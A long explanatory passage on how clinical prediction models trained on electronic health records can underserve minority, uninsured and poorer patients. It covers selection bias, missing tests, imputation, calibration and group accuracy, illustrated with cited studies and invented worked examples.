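# Why models trained on health records can be unfair to minority and disadvantaged patients

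## Health records, prediction models and what makes their output unfair

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning system that turns a patient's data into an estimated risk or score, such as the chance of having undetected diabetes or of returning to hospital within a month. Hospitals and insurers use the scores to decide who gets tests, alerts, appointments and extra care. Developers train many of these models on electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files of diagnoses, tests, measurements, prescriptions, notes and bills from a patient's care. The US federal office for health technology policy (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

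Some of these models work less well for certain patients, who tend to belong to racial and ethnic minorities, have little money or poor insurance, or live in deprived areas. The cause is often the data rather than the mathematics. Records reflect the care people received as well as the illnesses they had, and the gap between care and illness is widest for people who got the least care. A model that fits such records closely can therefore rate an under-served patient as healthy.

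### What a record contains and why it exists

The US government's guide *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* lists the typical contents of a record: demographic data, medical history and diagnoses, progress notes, test results and vital signs, treatment plans, prescriptions, radiology images, and insurance and billing information. Some of this is stored in coded fields that a computer can count, but the notes are mostly free text. A system may hold data from a single clinic or a whole hospital network, so when a patient moves between unconnected providers, each provider's records contain only part of the patient's history.

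Clinicians need health records to treat patients, and payers need them to settle bills. Billing has heavily shaped the data. *Using Electronic Health Records for the Learning Health System* reports that electronic records first supported clinical care but came to centre on billing after the creation of diagnosis-related groups, the codes that sort American hospital stays by the resources they are likely to use. The record is also a legal document. *Legal Process and Electronic Health Records*, a brief from AHIMA, the professional association for health information managers, defines the legal health record as the organisation's "business record", and American courts can admit it as evidence on that basis.

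These purposes don't require a representative sample of the population or regular measurements of everyone's health. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that a laboratory value exists only because a clinician decided the test was worth ordering. If nobody ordered the test, there is no value to recover from the database. The decision to order a test is also informative. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 common laboratory tests among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For most of the tests, whether and when they were ordered predicted three-year survival independently of the result.

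Sick people also generate far more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those whom anaesthetists had classed as gravely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those classed as healthy. Missing data can make patients look healthy. *Extracting research-quality phenotypes from electronic health records to support precision medicine* describes a patient whom doctors see only for a fracture. Pain may raise several blood pressure readings, making the patient look hypertensive, while the lack of any glucose test makes the same patient look like a suitable example of someone without diabetes.

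### Building a model that picks patients for a diabetes test

Diabetes is a good running example because a blood test can check the model's prediction. The test measures HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A value of 6.5% or more is in the diabetes range, and American guidelines classify values from 5.7% up to that threshold as prediabetes. Among American adults with diabetes, 23% are undiagnosed, so a health system that cannot test everybody has reason to decide whom to invite first.

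*Development, validation and recalibration of a prediction model for prediabetes* (Casacchia, Lenoir and colleagues, 2024) shows the usual steps in work on a model of this kind, at a medical centre in North Carolina.

The developers first chose the patients, 22,635 adults with an HbA1c result on file, so people whom no doctor had tested were left out. They then chose the inputs, the pieces of patient data that the model uses. From 35 candidates they kept eight: age, body mass index, random glucose, race, two cholesterol measures, estimated kidney function and smoking. The label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, was an HbA1c of 5.7% or more, which 26% of the patients had.

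Then a computer fits the model. In logistic regression, the method used in North Carolina, the estimated risk in its simplest form is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is an input and each b is a weight. Fitting means finding the weights under which the labels in the data are most probable. The only standard of success at this stage is agreement with the labels, and nothing in the procedure compares the labels with the patients' actual health. More elaborate machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with something more flexible but have the same dependence.

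The model outputs a risk between 0 and 1, and a clinic turns it into a decision by setting a threshold. The threshold depends largely on capacity, so a clinic that can test one person in ten takes the highest-scoring tenth. Someone then acts on the result. *Validating an Electronic Health Record Algorithm for Diabetes Screening Eligibility* describes an emergency department where a simpler rule, drawn from guidelines, triggered an alert for 796 of 2,963 patients. Elsewhere, researchers have tried text messages that encourage patients to come in for screening.

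### Four ways to describe accuracy

Suppose a model scores 2,000 people with no diabetes diagnosis, 1,000 from an affluent district and 1,000 from a deprived one, and all of them then have a blood test for diabetes. The counts in the table are made up.

| | Affluent district | Deprived district |
|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes, model flags | 24 | 32 |
| Has diabetes, model misses | 16 | 48 |
| No diabetes, model flags | 72 | 46 |
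| No diabetes, model does not flag | 888 | 874 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. It is 60% in the affluent district (24 of 40) and 40% in the deprived one (32 of 80). People with the condition whom the model does not flag are false negatives. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags. It is 7.5% in the affluent district and 5% in the deprived one.

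*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk have the disease. If the average predicted risk in the example were 4% in both districts, it would be correct for the affluent district but only half the true figure for the deprived one.

*AUROC* (some papers call it the C-statistic) is the probability that a model ranks a patient with the outcome above a patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Casacchia and colleagues' eight-input model had an AUROC of 0.763 on the hospital's own patients and 0.787 on participants in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which examines a representative sample of Americans whether or not a doctor has ordered tests for them. Both figures are respectable, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the predicted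 risk of every person in the deprived district were halved, the AUROC within that district would stay the same, but far fewer of its residents would cross the threshold for a test.

### What makes a score unfair

A model's output is unfair when patients with the same need get different scores, or suffer different rates of error, depending on their race, ethnicity, income, insurance or neighbourhood deprivation. In the table, a person with undetected diabetes has a 60% chance of an invitation in one district and 40% in the other. Statisticians have turned this idea into several formal criteria, which a model often cannot satisfy all at once. *Machine learning used to study risk factors for chronic diseases* instead adopts a definition based on consequences, from Panch and colleagues, which covers cases where applying an algorithm compounds existing inequities, including socioeconomic ones,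 and worsens disparities in health systems. Under this definition, a skewed score that nobody acts on would not count as bias, although it is plainly a warning.

A model can give two groups different average scores without being unfair. Diabetes is twice as common in the table's deprived district as in the other district, so a good model should give its residents higher risks on average. The problem is that the model flags fewer people there (78) than in the other district (96).

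*Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) applied established American risk scores to 9,987 adults without diagnosed diabetes from the same national survey. The Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which does not use race, predicted that 7% of white and 6% of Black adults surveyed in 1999–2000 would develop diabetes within eight years. According to national surveillance figures, the actual shares were 5% and 8%, so the score ranked the two groups in the wrong order. One possible reason is that Black participants had lower triglycerides, a blood fat that the score takes into account, without having less diabetes. The comparison is coarse because it sets group averages from a survey against national totals of reported cases, and it cannot show how the score treated two individuals with the same need.

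Researchers often get this distinction wrong. In their review of bias in records, *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) excluded 45 studies at the full-text stage because they showed only that groups differed, with no evidence that bias was the reason. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, accepting a difference in recorded rates as real when it may partly reflect who got a diagnosis. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* points out that poor access to insurance or under-diagnosis can misstate how common a condition is among vulnerable patients. Separating real differences from those produced by the records takes a measurement that does not depend on the care patients received.

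In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 186,449 people with linked general-practice records in UK Biobank, a research cohort that tested every participant's blood at enrolment regardless of clinical need. Of those whose HbA1c was in the diabetes range, 19% (1,245 people) had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The team trained two models with identical inputs, one to predict recorded diagnoses and one to predict the enrolment blood result, and used each to select 10% of the people without a diagnosis for testing.

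The model trained on recorded diagnoses found 32% of non-white participants with undetected diabetes-range values, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. The choice of label made no difference for white participants, so using recorded diagnoses disadvantaged only the non-white group. The higher sensitivity required many more tests, because the model trained on blood results selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants, against 26% for the other model. The yield per test was about 3% for both. Some of the extra cases may not be diabetes, because HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar. Biobank volunteers are also healthier and less deprived than the British population, so they are a poor guide to what happens to the poorest patients.

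### How records capture race and income

Race is a social category based on appearance, ancestry and history, and the categories differ between countries and change over time. Usually, American forms ask about race and Hispanic ethnicity, while British forms ask about ethnic group. People within one category vary widely in ancestry and health, and much of what they share is how institutions and other people treat them. A link between race and a diagnosis in the data can therefore reflect poverty, housing, discrimination or access to a doctor. Inherited biology plays a part in some conditions but not in others.

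The record reduces all of this to a field that the patient or a member of staff fills in, usually at registration, and that is sometimes blank or wrong. Researchers then often merge the entries into broader groups. Casacchia and colleagues used three groups (Black or African American, White or Caucasian, and Other). Jeong and colleagues mainly compared white and non-white groups, which puts people of South Asian and Caribbean descent together.

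Income is harder to establish from health records. Perets and colleagues note that socioeconomic data are often unrecorded, and that excluding patients with missing data skews the analysis. In research on ovarian cancer, for example, those patients had poorer survival. Records do include the type of insurance, in countries where that varies, and a home address, which billing staff have reason to keep up to date and which researchers can link to neighbourhood statistics. British studies often use the Townsend index, which rates small areas on unemployment, overcrowding, and lack of car or home ownership. Because the index describes areas rather than households, a poor household in a well-off area gets the same score as its neighbours.

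Partly for this reason, the research focuses mostly on race. In *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies on equity in healthcare AI and found 20 empirical studies. Of the 20, 16 examined race or ethnicity, 8 examined socioeconomic status, and all but one used American data.

### Where unfairness enters

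Two reviews have tried to classify the sources of bias in health records and in the models that use them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 studies and sorted the problems into six types: implicit, selection, measurement, confounding, algorithmic and temporal bias. They placed these along the stages of data preparation, training and deployment. Perets and colleagues reviewed 116 studies and grouped the sources of bias into six categories by origin: past clinical trials, missing or badly labelled data, clinicians' implicit bias, referral and admission, disparities in diagnosis or risk, and devices and algorithms.

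The two lists' categories do not match exactly. Perets and colleagues use "implicit bias" to mean clinicians' unconscious stereotypes, whereas Chen and colleagues use it for almost any prejudice already present in the data. Eleven of Chen and colleagues' 20 studies dealt with implicit bias and only one with measurement bias, which includes faulty labels, even though a model learns to reproduce its labels. None of the models in the 20 studies had reached real clinical use.

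Several sources of unfairness can affect the same patient. A woman with undetected diabetes and no insurance, living in a poor district, may have no health record if she has never been able to afford a doctor. Any record she does have may lack the tests that would have shown her risk, or include readings from a device that works less well on dark skin. Without a diagnosis on file, she is labelled healthy in the training data, and a model that predicts spending as a measure of need will underestimate hers because her bills are small. Her notes also contain the judgements of the clinicians who wrote them, and the developers may have included her race in the formula. The clinic then uses a threshold to decide whether her score is high enough to contact her. If it sends a text message, she may miss it because she has changed her number, or be unable to take a morning off work for an appointment.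 If the hospital audits the model against its own records, a prediction that she does not have diabetes will count as correct, and her missing test will leave another gap in the data for the next model.

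## Who is in the records and who is missing

A training set includes only patients who managed to get care, got enough of it in one place, met the developers' inclusion rules and, for some datasets, volunteered. Poor and minority patients are usually less likely to meet these conditions. The result is selection bias, a distortion that arises because the people in the data differ systematically from the people the model will score.

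### Getting care at all

In the United States, insurance largely determines who gets into the records in the first place. According to the CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026), 21.9% of Hispanic adults aged 18 to 64 had no health insurance in 2025, against 11.3% of Black, 8.5% of white and 4.9% of Asian adults. The rate was 18.1% in states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 9.0% in states that had. These rates will probably rise. Fortune (2026) reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that recent changes to Medicaid could leave 10 million more Americans uninsured over a decade.

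Uninsured people still appear in the records, but they are more likely to put off care. In *Health and Health Care Experiences of Uninsured Immigrants*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, 46% of uninsured immigrant adults had delayed or gone without care because of cost or lack of coverage, compared with 14% of those with insurance.

Besides insurance, *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) lists money, transport and distance among the factors that affect who ends up in a record. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, three in ten immigrant parents said a child of theirs had delayed or skipped care in the past year because of cost or lack of insurance, immigration fears, or the lack of services at a convenient time or place.

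Fear and distrust have grown among immigrants. The share of immigrant adults who had skipped or postponed care rose from 22% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, though only about a fifth of those who went without care in 2025 cited immigration concerns. Among immigrants who were probably undocumented, the share rose from 43% to 58%, according to Fernández-Rhodes, Santana Aponte and Crookes (2026) in *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research*. They argue that undocumented people who do seek care may come later, when their disease is more severe.

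### Staying with one health system

Patients who get care may still have records too short or scattered to use. *Impact of discontinuity in health insurance on resource utilization*, a 2010 paper, followed Americans who had Medicaid at some point in a two-year period and found that 53.2% had it throughout, while 16.7% moved in or out more than once. Those with continuous coverage were older and poorer, had more chronic conditions and were much less likely to have a job (17%, against 48% of those who switched once). A dataset limited to people with two unbroken years of Medicaid would therefore keep sicker, poorer enrollees and lose many of the working poor.

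Researchers have a good reason to require continuous enrolment in an insurance plan, since a gap in a record may only mean that the patient went elsewhere for care. *Trends in Chronic Kidney Disease Care in the US* required at least a year of continuous enrolment before and after each patient's starting date. Its patients were more often white, and less often Asian, Black or Hispanic, than the general population. The enrolment rule explains only part of this difference, because the study also left out everyone without commercial insurance or a Medicare Advantage plan (a private version of the public insurance for older people).

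A milder rule requires patients to get their primary care from the organisation that holds the records. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* recommends this to get more complete histories, but the rule would exclude people who have no regular doctor and rely on the emergency department.

### Inclusion rules and complete records

Developers also discard patients whose records contain little data. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four databases covering almost 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, only 41% of patients had a recorded diagnosis, 33% had a recorded medication and 18% had records spanning six years or more. Sixteen of the 19 filters removed significantly more Black than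 white patients there. At Columbia University's medical centre in New York, American Indian and Alaska Native patients were the worst affected among the groups of known race. These counts don't measure how large the gaps were, and with millions of records even a small gap is statistically significant. But real projects usually apply several filters together, so the losses can add up.

Patients of unknown race lost even more. They made up 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia, so a developer who drops them to compare racial groups would exclude most Columbia patients before applying any other rule.

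Acitores Cortina and colleagues did not examine income, and other evidence on it is mixed. *NHANES‐Derived Machine Learning Model for Early Identification of Frailty Risk in CKM* describes a model of frailty in people with linked heart, kidney and metabolic disease. The model's developers excluded 2,293 people with missing data. Of these, 28.7% had not finished high school, compared with 14.7% of the people they kept, and their average income was 2.84 times the poverty line, compared with 3.27. The data came from the national health survey, not patient records, so they show that excluding people with missing data can disproportionately remove poorer and less educated people even when researchers set out to examine everyone.

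Among 454,612 young adults at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* found almost no difference in Medicaid coverage between patients with enough data for the study and those without. Sixty per cent had too little data, and Medicaid covered 21.6% of them, compared with 23.2% of the rest. Excluding patients with too little data would therefore have slightly raised the share of poorer patients.

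Rusanov and colleagues found that ill patients have far more entries in their records, so completeness rules that require a minimum number of entries also favour the sick. By contrast, *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* warns that insurance claims databases may contain too many healthy people, because those with existing conditions can struggle to get cover.

### Volunteering for a biobank

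Some developers train models on biobanks, research collections that link volunteers' samples and measurements to their health records. UK Biobank has half a million participants, 94% of them white. Kundu, Shi and colleagues note in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) that UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general population, while hospital biobanks have too many people with particular diseases.

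The American programme All of Us set out to recruit people whom research usually misses. Four-fifths of its participants come from under-represented groups, which include rural and low-income people as well as racial minorities. Of the 287,012 participants whose linked records Acitores Cortina and colleagues used, 54% were white and 20% Black. Most of the filters for complete records barely changed those proportions, although the rules on length of observation left fewer than 2% of participants.

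A biobank that recruits from a hospital's patient list cannot reach people who are not patients. Fernández-Rhodes and colleagues point to a lack of multilingual staff, time and trust as further reasons why immigrants, 15% of the US population, rarely take part. Few genetic studies record whether participants are immigrants, so nobody knows how many are missing. The gaps are larger worldwide. In *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025), Wang, Boyd and colleagues estimate that the United States and Britain, with 5.1% of the world's people, accounted for 50–60% of research on health records in 2024, while South Asia, with 24.2%, accounted for 1.8%.

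### How selection distorts a risk estimate

Missing people do not automatically make a model wrong. Write X for a patient's inputs, Y for the outcome and S = 1 for being in the training data. Developers usually want P(Y | X), the risk for anyone with those inputs, but the model learns P(Y | X, S = 1), the risk among the people selected. For an illness, Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds of illness in the data = odds in the population × P(S = 1 | ill, X) / P(S = 1 | well, X).

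The fraction is the chance that an ill person is in the data divided by the chance that a well person with the same inputs is. If it equals 1, the model can learn the right risk however many people are missing. If it equals 2 for everybody, every risk comes out too high, but the odds ratios between patients are still correct. If it varies from one kind of patient to another, the model learns a false link between inputs and outcome.

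Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill and 900 are well, so the true rate of illness is 10% in both. In the well-served group, 80 of the ill and 360 of the well appear in the records. People in the poorly served group go to a doctor only when they must, so 40 of the ill and 90 of the well appear. The last two rows of the table use different barriers for the poorly served group.

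| | Ill people in the record | Well people in the record | Fraction | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served group | 80 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 80% / 40% = 2 | 18% |
| Poorly served group | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% / 10% = 4 | 31% |
| The same group, if barriers deter ill and well people equally | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 40% / 20% = 2 | 18% |
| The same group, if illness costs people their jobs and insurance | 20 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 20% / 40% = 0.5 | 5% |

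A model given a patient's group, or something close to it such as a postcode, will estimate a much higher risk for the poorly served group (31% against 18%), although the two groups are equally ill. But if ill people are more likely to lose their insurance cover, the same group looks healthier than it is. Selection can therefore raise or lower a poorly served group's apparent risk. If the barriers deter ill and well people in equal proportion, the group's apparent risk is the same as the well-served group's, even though only half as many of its members are in the data.

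The inflated risk may not bring the group more help, because 60 of its 100 ill people have no record and so get no score, compared with 20 in the well-served group. For patients who have a record, 31% is correct as long as the hospital scores only the kind of patient it has always seen. It becomes wrong when the hospital writes to every resident of the district, or when a change in insurance law brings in people who used to stay away.

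Weiskopf and colleagues predict that the link between gout and poverty will look stronger in health records than it is in the population, because poverty limits access to care and gout creates a need for it. The use of care is what epidemiologists call a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Weiskopf and colleagues illustrate the effect with invented numbers, and *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (2026) notes that most demonstrations have been theoretical or simulated. It gives a rare example from real records, on obesity, diabetes and torn shoulder tendons. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has a good general estimate of how large the distortion usually is.

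### Correcting for selection, or limiting the damage

The standard correction is to weight each recorded patient by the inverse of their chance of being in the data. In the poorly served group, each recorded ill person would count 2.5 times and each recorded well person 10 times, which gives back the true totals of 100 ill and 900 well. But the chances used here (40% and 10%) depend on people who are not in the data. All the methods that Kundu and colleagues considered performed badly when the assumed model of selection was wrong.

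Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, aim for less than a correction. They calculate a ceiling on a model's average error in the whole population:

error in the population ≤ average over recorded patients of (w × φ × error).

The weight w is large for patients whose known characteristics, such as age or income, are rarer in the data than in the population. The factor φ accounts for other characteristics that affect selection, for which developers know only the population averages and variances. Developers calculate φ for each patient using the values of these characteristics that would make such a patient most common. The result is a worst case that they can compute without outcome data from outside the hospital.

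Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 All of Us participants by simulating selection on characteristics such as income and insurance. The ceiling held in 97% of the prediction tasks, compared with 82% for the best rival method. They then treated one Boston hospital's records as the biased data and All of Us as the population, and their estimate was close to the real loss of performance for hypertension and type 2 diabetes. All of Us participants are volunteers, so they don't perfectly represent the American population.

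The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, every kind of person in the population must have some chance of being in the data, but people who never see a doctor have none. Second, once the developers know the characteristics that drive selection, the outcome must not further affect who is included. The worked example breaks the second condition because illness brings people into the records. Measures of general health might capture part of this effect.

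With small samples or very strong selection, the calculated ceiling can fall below the true error. The ceiling also applies to the average error across all patients, so a model could stay under it while failing badly on uninsured patients. Liu and colleagues list bounds for separate groups as future work.

### What small numbers do to accuracy

Even if selection were harmless, a group with few patients could get worse predictions. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, introduced a way to split a difference in error between two groups into parts with different remedies. They imagine training the model many times on different random samples, and they show that each group's average error is the sum of three terms. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

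gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

*Noise* (N) is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. *Bias* (B), in the purely statistical sense used here, is the error that arises because the typical trained model differs from the best possible one, for instance because a straight-line formula cannot fit a curved relationship. *Variance* (V) is the error that arises because a different sample would have produced a different model.

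Having few patients from a group mainly increases variance, because a handful of unusual cases can change the model's predictions for everyone like them. It can also increase bias. Training maximizes total agreement with the labels, so if a risk factor works differently in 3% of patients, a simple model matches more labels by fitting the other 97%. Training a separate model for each group may not solve these problems. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag tried it, errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer people to learn from.

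Training on more patients reduces variance. Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that a group's error typically follows a curve of the form αn^−β + δ, where n is the number of training cases and δ is the error that remains however many cases are added. In census data on income, going from 1,000 to 10,000 cases cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. If the groups differ in noise, however, closing the gap requires either new variables or worse predictions for some people.

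Their hospital experiment shows that group size does not fully explain differences in accuracy. They predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston from the first 48 hours of clinical notes. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 71% for white patients. Black and Hispanic patients died at almost the same rate (10.9% and 10.3%), but the error rates of their predictions were very different. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another, which suggests that the notes left out something that mattered more for some groups.

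The split assumes that the labels are right, a question that Chen, Johansson and Sontag expressly set aside. Death in hospital is a reliable label, but many diagnoses are not. More data from the same source also does not correct for selection. In the worked example, it would only make the wrong figure of 31% more precise.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

A hospital has usually used all its own records already, so extra patients have to come from elsewhere. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether adding such patients helps. For each of 12 American hospitals in a large intensive-care database, they trained a model on 1,000 patients, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or one of the others.

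At one hospital, every added hospital made predictions more accurate for Black patients, white patients and patients overall, but almost every one made them less accurate for patients recorded as "Other". The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital. "Recalibrated" means that the researchers then adjusted the scores to match the outcomes of 200 further patients.

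| | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Median choice | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Worst choice | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Best choice, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median choice, recalibrated | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst choice, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues tried three obvious ways of choosing which data to add for a patient group: data from the hospital with the largest share of that group, data from as many of the group's patients as possible, and data from the hospital whose patients were most similar. None of these predicted whether the group would benefit. They recommend combining a careful choice of data with recalibration, but in their averages recalibration removed the risk of harm only for white patients and made the worst case worse for Black and "Other" patients.

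The gains did track what Tan and colleagues call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. When an added hospital reduced a group's discrepancy, the model's accuracy for that group tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, because accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the discrepancy. The measure is hard to use for choosing data in advance, since calculating it requires the outcomes of patients like those the model will score.

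Some of the instability is probably chance. One of the 12 hospitals had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven. In a second experiment, on deaths at the Boston hospital, adding data from emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and raised it for white patients by 1.6. Only 17 of the urgent admissions were Black patients, so a 4.2-point drop amounts to less than one person. The study compared only racial groups, so it cannot show whether borrowed data help or harm poorer patients.

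## Missing tests and faulty measurements among the inputs

Patients in the training data still differ in what their records contain. One patient has a full set of blood results and another has none, and some of the recorded readings are wrong. Developers have to turn these records into numbers before they can fit a model, and how they do it affects some groups more than others.

### Why a missing test carries information

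Doctors usually order a test because they suspect a problem, which is why whether a test was ordered predicted survival, even without the result, in the Boston data of Agniel and colleagues. Most patients without a result are people nobody was worried about. Statisticians call this informative missingness, meaning that the absence of a test or entry is evidence about the patient or their care.

*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three other reasons why tests go missing. Some groups have poor access to care and get fewer tests however ill they are. Some guidelines suit certain groups of patients better than others. Heart failure guidelines have focused on men, who more often report chest pain, so a woman whose main symptom is fatigue may not get a heart scan. And clinicians often record a value only when they expect it to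 be abnormal, as when general practitioners weigh mainly patients who look underweight or overweight. The field is blank in each case, but a blank is good evidence of health only if a clinician saw the patient and found no cause for concern.

Poorer and minority patients do not always get fewer tests. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Boston hospital. Under clinical guidelines, doctors should measure these patients' blood lactate. After adjustment for severity and other factors, Black patients had slightly higher odds than white patients of getting a lactate test on the first day (an odds ratio of 1.19), and Hispanic and Asian patients had about the same odds as white patients. Privately insured patients had 7% more repeat tests. Unequal testing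 may be less likely under a firm guideline than in an emergency department, where staff decide case by case.

### Filling the gaps

Most statistical methods need a number in every field. Developers often replace a missing result with the average of the recorded ones, or with a normal value, assuming that a test nobody ordered would have been normal. Pradhan and colleagues, however, cite a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 prediction tools built on health records did not account for missing data.

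Suppose 100 people in each of two districts have undiagnosed diabetes and high blood glucose. Doctors have measured glucose in 80 of them in the affluent district and 40 in the deprived one. If the developer fills in each missing value with the average, 20 people in the first district and 60 in the second get an ordinary glucose value instead of a high one. The model then underestimates risk for three times as many people in the deprived district.

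A common refinement is to add a flag, an extra input that shows whether the patient had the test. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), on predicting bloodstream infections from catheters, explains that the flag lets a model use any information in the fact that a test is missing. This often makes predictions more accurate overall, but the model learns what a missing test means on average, and that average mostly reflects the larger group of patients.

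In another invented example, 4,000 untested patients come from a well-served group and 500 from a poorly served one. Forty patients in each set are ill, so the true risk is 1% in the well-served set and 8% in the poorly served one. A model given only the missing-test flag predicts the same risk for all 4,500, 80 / 4,500 or 1.8%, which is less than a quarter of the true risk for the poorly served patients. The example assumes that the data show who is ill, but they often don't when the missing test also supplies the label.

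It seems natural to fill each gap with the average of the patient's own group. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that this can make things worse for the group it is meant to help. For any single filled-in value,

average squared error = (filled value − true average of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values.

A developer who fills in missing measurements does not know their true average. Suppose doctors in a deprived area weigh only patients who look heavy. The patients they weigh average 90 kg and the rest average 70 kg, while all recorded weights in the region average 78 kg. Filling the gaps with the area's recorded average would give values 20 kg too high on average, and the regional average would give values 8 kg too high. But if the doctors had skipped patients at random, for lack of time, the missing weights would also average about 90 kg, and the area's average would be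 the right choice. The recorded data would be identical in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which method is fairer.

The team also simulated a majority group of 100,000 people and a minority group of 1,000, with the same illness having different signs in each group. For each of the three mechanisms, they deleted half of one measurement's values among the people affected, then compared several ways of filling the gaps. Overall AUROC was similar across methods. In the poor-access scenario, however, the minority's AUROC differed by more than 0.1 depending on whether the gaps were filled with the population average or the group average. Adding flags for missing values helped the minority when clinicians had measured according to what they expected to find, but hurt it when the gaps came from poor access. No method was best in every scenario, and the choice also affected fairness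 in real intensive-care records. The team advises developers to try several methods and compare the results for each group, since they can check predictions even when they cannot check the filled-in values.

### How much incomplete records matter

Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues studied the effect of such gaps on predictions. Nobody knows what is missing from a real record, so the researchers deleted entries from intensive-care records to imitate different levels of access to care. They deleted related entries together, because a record that lacks a diabetes diagnosis is likely to lack the insulin prescription too. If only the diagnosis were missing, a model could often infer it from the prescription.

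Predictions worsened more with these linked gaps than with random deletions, and they worsened most for groups that tend to get less care. Models predicting future hypertension and diabetes lost more accuracy for Black patients than for white patients. The researchers chose the size and pattern of the gaps, so the results show how harmful such gaps could be rather than how common they are.

Teeple, Smith and colleagues, in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, did the reverse and filled in real gaps. They studied a triage tool in use at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which predicts whether an emergency patient will need admission, an urgent procedure or intensive care. One of its inputs is the problem list, where clinicians enter a patient's conditions. A zero in this input can mean either that the patient does not have the condition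 or that nobody entered it. For 61,782 visits, the team replaced the list from arrival with the fuller list from the end of the visit.

The AUROC for admission rose from 0.77 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.74 to 0.80 for white patients. The share of admitted patients whom the model missed fell from 42% to 27% for Black patients and from 39% to 23% for white patients. Gaps in the problem list therefore made the model's predictions much worse, but by about the same amount in both groups, and Teeple and colleagues concluded that the gaps were unlikely to cause a large racial disparity in this tool.

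The method can only fill gaps that hospital staff filled during the visit. Afterward, the list was still empty for 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of white patients'. Black patients were also more likely to leave before anyone saw them (15% against 13%) and to go home from the emergency department (62% against 52%), so staff had less opportunity to complete their lists. Some of the added conditions may also have begun after the patient arrived, although leaving out sepsis and acute kidney injury, the two most likely to have done so, did not change the findings.

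### Adding laboratory results to an emergency model

Hospitals often improve a working model by giving it a new kind of data that only some patients have. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated this with 78,475 visits to an American emergency department between 2020 and 2022. The model predicted, three hours after arrival, whether the hospital would admit the patient. By then 83% of visits had laboratory results, including 92% of those that ended in admission and 77% of the others. The share was 79% for Black patients and 85% for white patients.

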